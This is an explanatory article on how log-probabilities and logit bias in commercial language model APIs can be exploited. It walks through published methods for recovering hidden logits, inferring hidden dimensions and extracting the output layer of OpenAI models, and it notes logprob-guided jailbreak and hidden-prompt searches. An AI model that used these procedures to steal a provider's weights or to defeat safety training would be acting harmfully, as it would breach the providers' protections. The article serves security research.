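# Log-probabilities and logit bias in language model APIs as an attack surface

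## What a language model API returns and what the user can change

A language model API (application programming interface) lets a program send text to a model on the provider's servers and get generated text back. Companies that keep their models' weights secret sell access this way. Many of these services have also offered two other features. One returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to particular words or word fragments. The other, logit bias, lets the user make the model more or less likely to pick certain words or fragments.

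Developers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used log-probabilities to detect when a provider had changed a model without notice. Both features are also part of the model's attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider can act on a system. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined them to recover the final layer of weights from two OpenAI models for under $20. Other researchers have used returned probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts or to guide a search for inputs that defeat a model's safety training.

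### From hidden vector to sampled token

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 of them. To produce the next token, the model runs the input through its layers and arrives at a hidden vector **h**, a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. It then multiplies **h** by its output matrix **W**, which has one row for each vocabulary token and d columns. The result is one raw score per token, the logit:

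z = **W** · **h**

In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the hidden dimension is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the output matrix holds about 131 million weights. The model computes all 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, which limits the patterns the logits can form, and attacks on the output matrix exploit that limit.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

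pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next position. The log-probability, or logprob, of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. Taking logarithms on both sides of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A logprob is therefore the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token at that position.

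Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and gives them the logits 4, 1 and −2. The exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to 57.45. The table shows the resulting probabilities and two variations that the user can produce.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 2 | Probability with a bias of +5 on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
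| A | 4 | 0.950 | −0.051 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| B | 1 | 0.047 | −3.051 | 0.175 | 0.035 |
| C | −2 | 0.002 | −6.051 | 0.039 | 0.259 |

Adding 10 to every logit changes them to 14, 11 and 8. Each exponential grows by a factor of exp(10), and so does their sum, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. An API that reports probabilities therefore returns the same values in both cases, and an outsider can learn only the differences between logits. The logprobs show these differences exactly. Those of A and B are 3 apart, just as their logits are, and those of A and C are 6 apart.

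Researchers can't recover the constant, so they set it by convention, and their choice doesn't affect anything useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues set the logit of the most likely token to zero, which would turn the example into 0, −3 and −6. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, subtract the average logit instead, which gives 3, 0 and −3.

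### What the user can set and read

Logit bias is a number that the user asks the API to add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. In the example, a bias of +5 raises C's logit from −2 to 3 and its probability from 0.002 to 0.259. The probabilities of A and B fall, although their logits are unchanged, because the sum in the denominator has grown. The ratio between A and B remains about 20 to 1. A bias of +100 would make the model choose C practically every time, and a bias of −100 would rule it out. OpenAI gives an example of a −100 bias in its help pages, using the prompt "Once upon a" and the word "time". The developer has to apply the bias to two tokens, because "time" with a leading space is a different token from "time" without one.

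In early 2024, when Carlini and colleagues carried out their attack, OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 on at most 300 tokens per request. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in response to the attack. OpenAI's chat API reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists the range as −100 to 100, but support for the bias parameter now depends on the model.

The system divides all logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, as the table shows for a temperature of 2, and values below 1 sharpen it. At 0.5, token A would have a probability of 0.998. Unlike logit bias, temperature cannot be applied to individual tokens. Some APIs compute the returned logprobs after this division and others before it. An attacker who knows the temperature loses little information either way, because the division can be reversed.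 At temperature 2, the gap between the logprobs of A and B shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and doubling it restores the original figure.

Top-k logprobs are the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position, which the API returns with the text. With k = 2, the example API would return A at −0.051 and B at −3.051 and leave out C. The user could work out C's probability by subtracting the probabilities of A and B from 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the remaining probability is spread over nearly all of them, so the user learns almost nothing about any one token by subtraction. The attack on OpenAI's models worked with k = 5, and the company's reference page now lists a maximum of 20.

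The logprobs an API returns can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average. Other customers' requests in the same processing batch can affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different machines. An attacker can average out the fluctuations by sending more queries.

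### Levels of access

How much an attacker can do depends on which of these outputs and settings an API exposes. Published research covers five main arrangements, listed here from least to most restrictive.

| Access | Numbers in the reply | Control over single logits |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | A score for every vocabulary token | None needed |
| Top-k logprobs with bias | Logprobs of the k most likely tokens | Yes |
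| Bias alone | None | Yes |
| One logprob per generated token | Logprob of the token the model picked | No |
| Text only | None | No |

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all logits. They developed their method for this level of access before turning to realistic ones. The closest commercial counterpart is an API that returns a logprob for every token in the vocabulary. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reported that Cohere and GooseAI did this. Such an API reveals as much as one that returns all logits, because only the differences between logits matter. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that most providers withhold the full list because it is large and expensive to send, and because it would help a competitor train an imitation of the model.

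In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the top k tokens and let users set a logit bias. This is much less restrictive than it looks, because a user can raise any token into the top k and read its logprob there. If an API allows bias but returns no logprobs, the user sees only the chosen token, but can still vary the bias to find the point where that token changes.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, studied the access level where the API returns one logprob per generated token, which they describe as the common commercial arrangement by mid-2026. The attacker sees the logprob of the token the model sampled and cannot request the logprob of any other token. At the text-only level, the API returns no logprobs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking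 for Directions*, give Anthropic's Claude API as an example of a text-only API.

The ranking is not strict everywhere. An API with bias alone and an API with one logprob per token each offer something the other lacks. Bias alone ranks higher here because attackers have achieved more with it. Carlini and colleagues used it to recover complete sets of logits, up to the unknowable constant, whereas Ellis and colleagues, using one logprob per token, estimated the hidden dimension with an average error of 23%. Some APIs also fall between the levels because they return top-k logprobs but accept no bias. Top-k logprobs remain fairly common. Of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token.

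### The attacker and the cost of an attack

The attacker considered here has an ordinary customer's access and can send any prompt, use any setting the API accepts and read the replies, but can't see the model's weights or gradients. Gradients are derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who holds the weights can compute gradients and use them to find inputs that produce a desired output, while a customer has to rely on trial and error. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the API leaks nothing through side channels such as response times. Ellis and colleagues drop that assumption and use timing to estimate how many layers a model has.

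Researchers often call this attacker "black-box", but they use the term for very different levels of access, so it is clearer to name the level. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a study of image classifiers, uses it for an attacker who sees the probability of every class. Labunets and colleagues reserve it for attackers who see only text, and call those who can read logprobs "graybox".

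Two measures of an attack are its query cost, the number of API calls, and its token cost, the number of billed tokens sent and received. The number of calls matters because providers limit how many requests a customer may send in a given time, while the number of tokens determines the price. An attacker who packs more into each request makes fewer calls but may pay for more tokens. The smallest possible request has one token in and one token out, though the API may add overhead. Carlini and colleagues counted seven extra tokens on every request to gpt-3.5-turbo, which brings the minimum to nine.

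Chauvin and colleagues calculate that sending GPT-4.1 a one-letter prompt every hour for a year, and requesting one token with its logprobs each time, would cost 14 cents. At that rate, a million requests cost about $16. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million queries to a commercial image classifier would cost $2,400. An attack that needs millions of queries can therefore be affordable, and rate limits may constrain it more than cost does.

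### Why a continuous score helps

Some attacks aim to steal the logprobs themselves, while others use them as a guide. Suppose an attacker wants a reply to open with a particular token, to which the model currently gives a logprob of −12. The attacker alters the prompt and the logprob rises to −11. If the API reports that token's logprob, one query is enough to show that the change helped. If the API returns only text, the attacker would see the token about once in 163,000 replies before the change and once in 60,000 after it, and would need a great many queries to notice the difference.

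Logprobs make random search possible. An attacker changes the input at random, keeps the change if the target token's logprob rises, and repeats. The same method works for longer targets, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The attacker can therefore add the tokens' logprobs to get a single score for the whole string.

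Ilyas and colleagues measured how the amount of output an attacker can see affects attacks on an image classifier. They altered photographs imperceptibly until the classifier assigned them to a wrong class chosen in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries when all class probabilities were visible, 49,624 when only the top class and its probability were visible, and about 2.7 million when only the top label was visible. Success rates fell only from 99% to 90%. In the label-only case, they had to construct a score by repeatedly adding random noise to an image and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. These ratios may not carry over to language models, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of adjusting pixels by tiny amounts.

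*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested jailbreaks and two kinds of text-recovery attack on seven models. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw logits needed about a hundred. The logits helped only attackers who adapted to each reply. Those who paraphrased a request until it worked gained nothing because they didn't use the logits.

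Kaneko and Baldwin explain the pattern with a formula. If each reply carries I bits of information about what the attacker wants to know, an attack with failure probability ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. Twice the information per reply would then mean half the queries, and their measurements for adaptive attacks follow that proportion closely. As a strict lower bound the formula goes too far. A reply that settled a yes-or-no question outright would carry one bit, and a single query would then be enough for any ε, where the formula demands about seven for a failure rate of 1%. It holds up better as a rule of thumb for how query cost scales.

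A yes-or-no answer can still be a useful signal, depending on the question. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht proved in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) that, for a well-behaved class of functions with a single minimum, a search that learns only which of two points is better converges at the same rate as one that reads noisy function values. "Did the attack succeed?" is a far less useful question, because early in a search the answer is no for nearly every candidate. A numerical answer can also be too coarse to help. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 100 while they gradually altered an image, the replies clustered at 0, 5 and 95, and small improvements did not show up.

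## Recovering unseen probabilities with logit bias

An attacker can use logit bias to recover the logprobs that an API leaves out of its replies. The attacker sends the same prompt many times, raises the logits of different tokens each time, and calculates from each reply the logprobs those tokens would have had without the bias. After enough queries, the attacker has a logit for every token in the vocabulary, up to an additive constant. The attacks on model weights and some of the attacks on hidden prompts start from these full lists.

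In November 2023, Morris, Zhao et al. published the basic procedure in *Language Model Inversion*, with one version for APIs that return the two highest logprobs and another for APIs that return none. A few months later, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. concurrently found ways to recover the probabilities with far fewer queries.

### Comparing each token with a reference

An attacker who adds a large bias b to five tokens can read their logprobs but can't recover the original values by subtracting b, because the bias also changes the sum in the softmax denominator. This shifts every token's logprob by an amount the attacker doesn't know. If the API returned logits instead, subtracting b would be enough.

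Comparing two tokens in the same reply removes the unknown amount. Let R be the most likely token for the prompt, and i the token the attacker wants to measure. The attacker adds b to the logit of i and reads the logprobs of both tokens. If S is the sum of the exponentials after the bias, the two readings are

y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + b − log S

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log S and leaves

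z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + b

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the sign of the bias reversed, but the three-token example confirms the version above. Tokens A, B and C have logits of 4, 1 and −2. A bias of 10 on C raises its logit to 8, and the API returns log-probabilities of about −4.019 for A and −0.019 for C. Subtracting C's value from A's gives −4, and adding the bias of 10 gives 6, the true gap between their logits. With the sign reversed, the result would be −14.

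When the API returns five logprobs, the attacker can use logit bias to raise four tokens at once. The reference token, which is the most likely unbiased token, takes the fifth place. Each query yields four logits as differences from the reference token's logit, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Finlayson and colleagues arrived at the same method. They add one query without any bias to learn the reference token's probability, which lets them convert the differences into actual probabilities.

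A minimal query to gpt-3.5-turbo used nine billed tokens in early 2024, or 2.25 tokens per logit. Carlini and colleagues reduced this by collecting logits at several output positions in one query. They give one token x a bias so large that the model produces it at every step, and give four other tokens a smaller bias that lifts them into the top five without displacing x. The reply is then a row of x's with a set of logprobs at each position. Each position acts as a new prompt, made up of the original text and one more x than the one before. A ten-token reply yields 40 logits for 18 billed tokens, or 0.45 tokens per logit. This helps an attacker who needs logits for many prompts but doesn't care what the prompts are.

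However, the biases have to suit every position in the reply. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI's API accepts only one set of biases per generation, and that a bias that works at one position may fail at the next.

### Doing without the reference token

The reference token takes up one of the five places in every reply. An attacker can free that place by using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against all other tokens combined by exp(b). If the token has probability p′ after the bias, its original probability was therefore

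p = p′ / (exp(b) · (1 − p′) + p′)

In the example, a bias of 10 raises C's probability to about 0.981, and the formula recovers its true probability of 0.0024. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both extended the formula to several raised tokens at once. In theory, five visible logprobs then give five logits per query, reducing the queries needed per logit from 0.25 to 0.2.

The term 1 − p′ loses precision when p′ is close to 1. With a bias of 30 on C, tokens A and B together keep a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p′ then rounds to 1, and the formula returns a probability of 1 for a token whose true probability is 0.0024. But if the bias is too small, the token never reaches the top five. Finlayson and colleagues found the numerical instability severe enough to recommend keeping the reference token.

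Hayase and colleagues solved the problem by setting each bias from a rough estimate of the token's logprob, which their application supplied in advance. A token with an estimated logprob of −12 gets a bias of 12, which gives it roughly even odds against all other tokens combined and keeps p′ well away from 1. Their first choice of bias worked more than 99% of the time, and a binary search found a better one when it didn't. An attacker without such estimates has to try several biases. When Carlini and colleagues tested the five-logit version, these repeated attempts raised the number of queries to 0.64 per logit, more than twice as many as the simpler method needed.

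### Measuring a token that never appears

Carlini and colleagues also considered an API much stricter than any they expected a provider to build. It returns only the logprob of the most likely token, and users can only lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it unchanged. This API never returns the logprob of an unlikely token t. But lowering t's logit slightly shrinks the softmax denominator, which makes every other token slightly more likely.

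Let N be the sum of the exponentials before the bias, and p the probability of t. Lowering the logit of t by 1 multiplies its exponential by 1/e, so the sum becomes N · (1 + (1/e − 1) · p). The top token's own logit doesn't change. If its logprob is y before the bias and y′ after it, then

y − y′ = log(1 + (1/e − 1) · p)

and solving for p gives

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

The attacker needs one query without bias, then one query for each token. The method's weakness is its precision, since the difference between the two readings could be off by, for example, one millionth.

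| True probability of t | Rise in the top token's logprob | Range of the attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0653 | 0.0999985 to 0.1000015 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000063 | −0.0000006 to 0.0000026 |

The error hardly matters for the more likely token, but for the unlikely one it is larger than the signal, and the estimate may come out negative. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.00001 and most tokens fall below it, so the method works worst on most of the vocabulary.

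A stronger negative bias would barely help, because even banning t raises the top token's logprob by only about p, the probability of t. A large positive bias changes that logprob far more, but t then replaces the original top token in the reply. Morris and colleagues avoid this by using an API that returns two logprobs. They bias t enough to rank first, then use the second logprob to measure how far the original top token has fallen. This also takes one query per token, without the loss of precision.

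### Searching without logprobs

All these methods require the returned logprobs to reflect the bias, and in March 2024 OpenAI changed its API so that logprobs no longer reflected it. Morris and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who sees only the chosen token can measure logits. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the smallest bias that makes it pick token i equals the gap between i's logit and the highest unbiased logit. The attacker can find this bias by binary search.

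In the example, C is 6 below A. If the attacker knows only that the gap lies between 0 and 100, the first query adds 50 to C, and C wins. Biases of 25, 12.5 and 6.25 also make C win, but 3.125 does not. The attacker then tries 4.69, 5.47 and 5.86, and A wins each time. After these eight queries, the attacker knows the gap lies between 5.86 and 6.25. Each query halves the interval, so narrowing a range of 100 to a width of ε takes log₂(100/ε) queries. For a width of one millionth, that is about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000.

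Morris and colleagues instead start from a small bias, double it until the token becomes the model's top choice, and then repeatedly halve the search range. Searches for different tokens are independent, so they can run at the same time. On a copy of Llama 2 that simulated such an API, binary search produced useful logits in fewer queries than sampling replies and counting tokens. Unlikely tokens almost never appear in samples, but binary search measures them as quickly as any others.

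OpenAI caps the bias at 100, so the search can't measure a logit gap larger than 100 unless the attacker also lowers the leading tokens' logits, which extends the range to almost 200. Carlini and colleagues rarely needed to do this because, for most models and the prompts they used, every token's logit was within 100 of the highest.

### Testing many tokens in one query

Binary search on one token reveals little per query, because each query has only two possible outcomes. Carlini and colleagues learn more from each query by biasing up to 300 tokens at once. The winner's biased logit must be at least as high as that of every other token, so a single reply gives one inequality for each of the other tokens. In the three-token example, adding a bias of 3.5 to B and 5 to C gives A, B and C biased logits of 4, 4.5 and 3, so B wins. The attacker learns that B's original logit is at most 3.5 below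 A's and that C's is at least 1.5 below B's.

The attacker keeps a lower and an upper bound for every token and tightens them after each reply. The attacker can also combine inequalities. If token B is close to A and C is far below B, then C is far below A, even if no query compared A and C directly. Finding the tightest bounds that follow from all the replies is a shortest-path problem on a graph of the tokens. For 300 tokens, a computer can solve it in about the time the API takes to answer.

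How much each reply reveals depends on the choice of biases. The attacker sets them so that all tokens would tie if each logit lay at an assumed point in its interval. A point near the top, about 98% of the way up when there are 300 tokens, works better than the middle. If the attacker assumes the middle, tokens with wide intervals win too often, and the attacker learns little about the rest. With the higher point, a token beats the reference token only if its true logit is in the top 2% of its interval. The chance that none of the 300 tokens does so is 1 in 301, which gives the reference token an equal share of wins among the 301 tokens.

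Carlini and colleagues compared all their methods by the number of queries needed per logit and the average number of bits in the recovered logits that matched the true ones.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four others per query | Top 5 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Five tokens per query, no reference | Top 5 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Bias of −1, watching the top token | Top 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
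| Binary search, one token per query | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many tokens per query, middle of the interval | None | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Many tokens per query, near the top of the interval | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the best method takes 370,000 queries to recover a full list of 100,000 logits, about 15 times as many as with five logprobs, and precision falls from 23 bits to 18. On a strict API, an attacker loses more precision by using a poor method than by losing access to logprobs. The search over many tokens uses no logprobs, but it recovers almost three times as many bits of precision as the trick with a bias of −1, which does use them.

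### The lower bound

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much room for improvement is left. Suppose every logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100, independently of the others. Pinning one down to a width of ε takes log₂(100/ε) bits of information. A reply names one token, and if the attacker can bias only 300 tokens at a time, it carries roughly log₂(300) bits, or 8.2. The attacker therefore needs at least

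log₂(100/ε) / log₂(300) ≈ 0.81 + 0.12 · log₂(1/ε)

queries per logit. At 18 bits of precision the minimum is about 3.0, and the best method used 3.7. Removing the limit of 300 tokens would only halve the minimum, since a reply that could name any of 100,000 tokens carries about 16.6 bits.

The calculation treats the logits as independent and evenly spread, but real logits are neither. Carlini and colleagues expect most of them to cluster around a central value, so an attacker who starts with a good guess about where they lie needs less information than the formula gives. The logits also depend on one another because the output layer is low-rank, which can reduce the information needed by much more.

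### Rounding reveals the constant

All these methods recover only the differences between logits. In exact arithmetic, the additive constant common to all the logits would stay hidden, but *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding can reveal it.

The 32-bit numbers that many systems use for this step are not evenly spaced. They are 2⁻¹⁹ apart between 16 and 32, and twice as far apart between 32 and 64. Chen and Gong compare a model that gives two tokens the logits 30 and 28 with one that gives them 29.875 and 27.875, which produces the same probabilities. They add a bias of 2 to the leading token and slightly more than 4 to the other, so the other token should have a slightly higher logit in both models. In the first model, the biased logits are at about 32, where the spacing is too wide to represent the small difference. The system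 rounds them to the same value, and the leading token wins if the system's tie-breaking rule favors it. In the second model, the biased logits are just below 32, where the spacing is narrow enough to preserve the difference, so the other token wins.

An attacker can recover the exact original logits of two tokens by repeating such comparisons around a power of two. This takes at most 52 queries, including two to select the tokens, and requires a known range for the logits, scores that stay the same from query to query, and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Chen and Gong needed about 119 queries on average when they didn't know the right range in advance and searched two candidates. They succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of the widely used open-source serving programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

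Once the attacker has the differences between logits, finding the constant takes little extra work. For a small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, Chen and Gong needed about 14,000 token choices per input to find the relative logits by binary search, and about 260 more to find the constant. The constant supplies a component of the output matrix that can't be recovered from the differences alone.

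Chen and Gong ran all of these tests on servers they controlled. In a separate test, they changed only the number of inputs the server processed together, and the logits moved by a few units in the last binary digit. This changed 15 of 16 recovered pairs. A commercial API that mixes requests from many customers would be harder to attack.

### APIs whose answers vary

Variation between replies also affects the coarser methods, because an attacker assembles a full list from thousands of separate queries. If the model's output differs slightly between queries, the collected values are inconsistent with each other. Finlayson and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's API in early 2024. They suggest that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each producing slightly different logprobs, and that every request went to one of them at random.

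Their solution uses two reference tokens instead of one. The attacker leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased, so the difference between their logprobs stays the same when the attacker biases other tokens. In the example, the logprobs of A and B stay 3 apart whatever the bias on C. If another copy of the model puts them 3.0004 apart, the attacker can tell which copy produced each reply. The attacker then sorts the replies by this difference and completes the list for one copy.

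With a second reference token, a top-five reply can include only three measured tokens. With n copies, only one reply in n belongs to the list the attacker is completing. For a vocabulary of v tokens and k visible logprobs, the method therefore takes nv/(k − 2) calls on average. With four copies, a vocabulary of 100,000 and five logprobs, that is about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000.

The method assumes a small number of distinct outputs, and Finlayson and colleagues chose four for their cost estimate. If the logprobs drift continuously, as the fluctuations that Chauvin and colleagues recorded in GPT-4.1 may suggest, the attacker has no fixed fingerprints to sort by and has to average repeated readings instead.

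### Fewer queries through the low-rank output

The hidden vector determines every logit, so with a hidden dimension of 4,096, about 4,096 measured logits should in principle be enough to calculate the other 96,000. Finlayson and colleagues worked out how to do this.

The attacker first collects full lists of logits for d different prompts, where d is the hidden dimension. If none of these lists is a combination of the others, they form a basis, so every list the model can produce is a weighted sum of them. For a new prompt, the attacker measures the gaps between one token's logit and those of d other tokens, which gives d equations for the d unknown weights. The attacker then solves for the weights and computes the rest of the list without further queries.

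For example, suppose a model has only three tokens, A, B and C, and a hidden dimension of 1. The attacker already has one full list, in which B is 3 below A and C is 6 below A. Every other list must be a multiple of this one. If a new prompt puts B at 1 below A, then C must be 2 below A, so the attacker doesn't need to measure it.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo. They assumed a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096, five visible logprobs and a precision of one millionth. Their estimates correspond to a price of $5 per million calls.

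| Method | Calls per full list | Cost of 4,096 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search without logprobs | 2.7 million | $54,000 |
| Five tokens per call, no reference | 20,000 | $410 |
| Four tokens per call, one reference | 25,000 | $512 |
| Three tokens per call, two references, four copies | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Low-rank shortcut | 800 | Requires these lists first |

The figures for binary search here differ from those of Finlayson and colleagues, who give 800,000 calls and $16,384. Their figures match a base-10 logarithm, but binary search halves the interval at each step, so the logarithm must be base 2, which raises both figures by a factor of 3.3. The corrected cost overstates what an attacker would have to pay today, because the original estimate covers only the one-token search. At the same price per call, the best method of Carlini and colleagues would collect the 4,096 lists for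 about $7,600, at slightly lower precision.

The shortcut takes 800 calls with the unstable method at five tokens per call. With a reference token it takes about 1,000, still 24 times fewer than measuring the whole vocabulary. It also works without logprobs, where binary search on 4,096 tokens takes about 109,000 calls, compared with 2.7 million for the whole vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that hiding logprobs offers less protection than the cost of a full binary search implies.

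The method saves queries only after someone has collected the basis, so it can't reduce the queries needed to collect it. It helps an attacker who needs the logits for more than d prompts, such as one training an imitation of the model or reconstructing many hidden prompts. One person could also collect the basis and publish it for others to use. The basis would remain valid for as long as the provider kept the same output matrix, even if other parts of the model changed.

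## Extracting the output layer of OpenAI's models

A model uses the same output matrix for every prompt, so an attacker who collects enough full lists of logits can work out the hidden dimension and then the matrix, up to a linear transformation that no number of queries can determine. Carlini and colleagues tried this method on five OpenAI models and published the results in March 2024. Finlayson and colleagues applied nearly the same attack to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

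### Why the logits reveal the hidden dimension

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The rows of its output matrix are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the token's row by the hidden vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. Three prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D |
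|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The third hidden vector equals the first plus twice the second. Matrix multiplication preserves such relations, so the third list of logits is also the first plus twice the second. For token D, that gives 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0. Every hidden vector of length two is some combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any further prompt will produce a combination of the first two lists. This model's four logits therefore vary in only two independent ways rather than four.

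The same holds for any hidden dimension d. If the columns of a matrix **H** are the hidden vectors for n prompts, the collected logits form the matrix

**Q** = **W** · **H**

The rank of **Q**, its number of linearly independent columns, is at most d. It equals d if the output matrix has full rank and the prompts' hidden vectors span all d dimensions.

Subtracting the average logit from each list removes its unknown constant. The three lists become (0, −1, 0, 1), (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25) and (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), and the third is still the first plus twice the second. An attacker who has set each prompt's top logit to zero needs to do this subtraction first, because the constants may otherwise add a spurious dimension.

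### Finding the drop

Measured logits contain small errors, so no list is ever an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a product of three others:

**Q** = **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ

The columns of **U** are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal entries of **Σ**, the singular values, measure how far the collected lists extend in each direction. In the example, the singular values are about 4.12, 2.45 and 0. If the attacker misread C's logit for the third prompt as 3.001, the last value would be about 0.0002. That is still 10,000 times smaller than the second value, so the attacker can tell that the model has two dimensions. On a real model, the attacker sorts the singular values and looks for the largest ratio between consecutive values.

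The attacker needs more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The number of large singular values grows by one with each new prompt until it reaches 2,048, then stops growing.

Logits for slightly more than d tokens are enough to find the dimension d, because a subset of that many rows of **Q** almost always has the same rank as the whole matrix. For a model with 2,048 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, this reduces the number of logits needed per prompt by a factor of almost 50. Recovering the whole output matrix still requires a logit for every token.

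### Recovering the matrix up to a transformation

The decomposition also gives the attacker a version of the output matrix. Multiplying the first d columns of **U** by their singular values produces a matrix **W̃** with one row per token and d columns, which satisfies

**W̃** = **W** · **G**

where **G** is an unknown d-by-d matrix. Each column of **W̃** is a mixture of the true columns, in proportions the attacker doesn't know.

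More queries don't help, because different models can produce identical logits. For example, doubling the first column of the four-token model's output matrix changes its rows to (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (4, −1). If the earlier layers are then changed to halve the first entry of every hidden vector, the third prompt has the hidden vector (0.5, 2), and D's logit is 4 · 0.5 − 2 = 0, as before. All other logits also stay the same, so nobody could tell the two models apart through an API.

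Most real models normalize the hidden vector, rescaling it to a fixed length, shortly before applying the output matrix. This rules out some alternatives, such as halving one entry, because they would change the length, but it doesn't rule out rotations, which preserve it. Carlini and colleagues proved that one can rotate the vectors inside a transformer, cancel the rotation wherever a layer takes them as input, and get the same outputs with a different output matrix. The proof covers all the common transformer designs, so at least a rotation always remains unknown.

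In LLaMA 7B, **G** would have about 17 million entries, compared with 131 million in the output matrix. An attacker could roughly halve the number of unknowns by reducing the ambiguity to a rotation. This is possible because normalized vectors lie on a sphere, which the output matrix stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid takes about d²/2 lists of logits. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that this would cost $1,056 for OpenAI's babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices, assuming a hidden dimension of 4,650 for the latter. The computing time is a bigger obstacle because it grows with the sixth power of d. The researchers fitted the ellipsoid of a model with 64 dimensions. The same calculation for babbage-002, which has 1,536 dimensions, would take roughly 190 million times as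 long.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a way to remove even the rotation, but leave it to future work. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take, and in principle only the correct **G** would place every recovered weight on an allowed value. Finding this **G** is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case, though particular cases may be easier.

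### Checks on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six models whose weights they could inspect. To measure the error in a recovered matrix, they found the **G** that aligned it best with the true one, then calculated the root-mean-square difference between the two matrices' entries.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Error in the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
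| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialized matrix would differ from the true weights by about 0.02, which is 33 to 670 times the errors in the table. The alignment step makes the results look only slightly better than they are. In LLaMA 7B, it adjusts 4,096 numbers to fit the 32,000 entries of each column, so a random matrix aligned in the same way would keep about 93% of its error.

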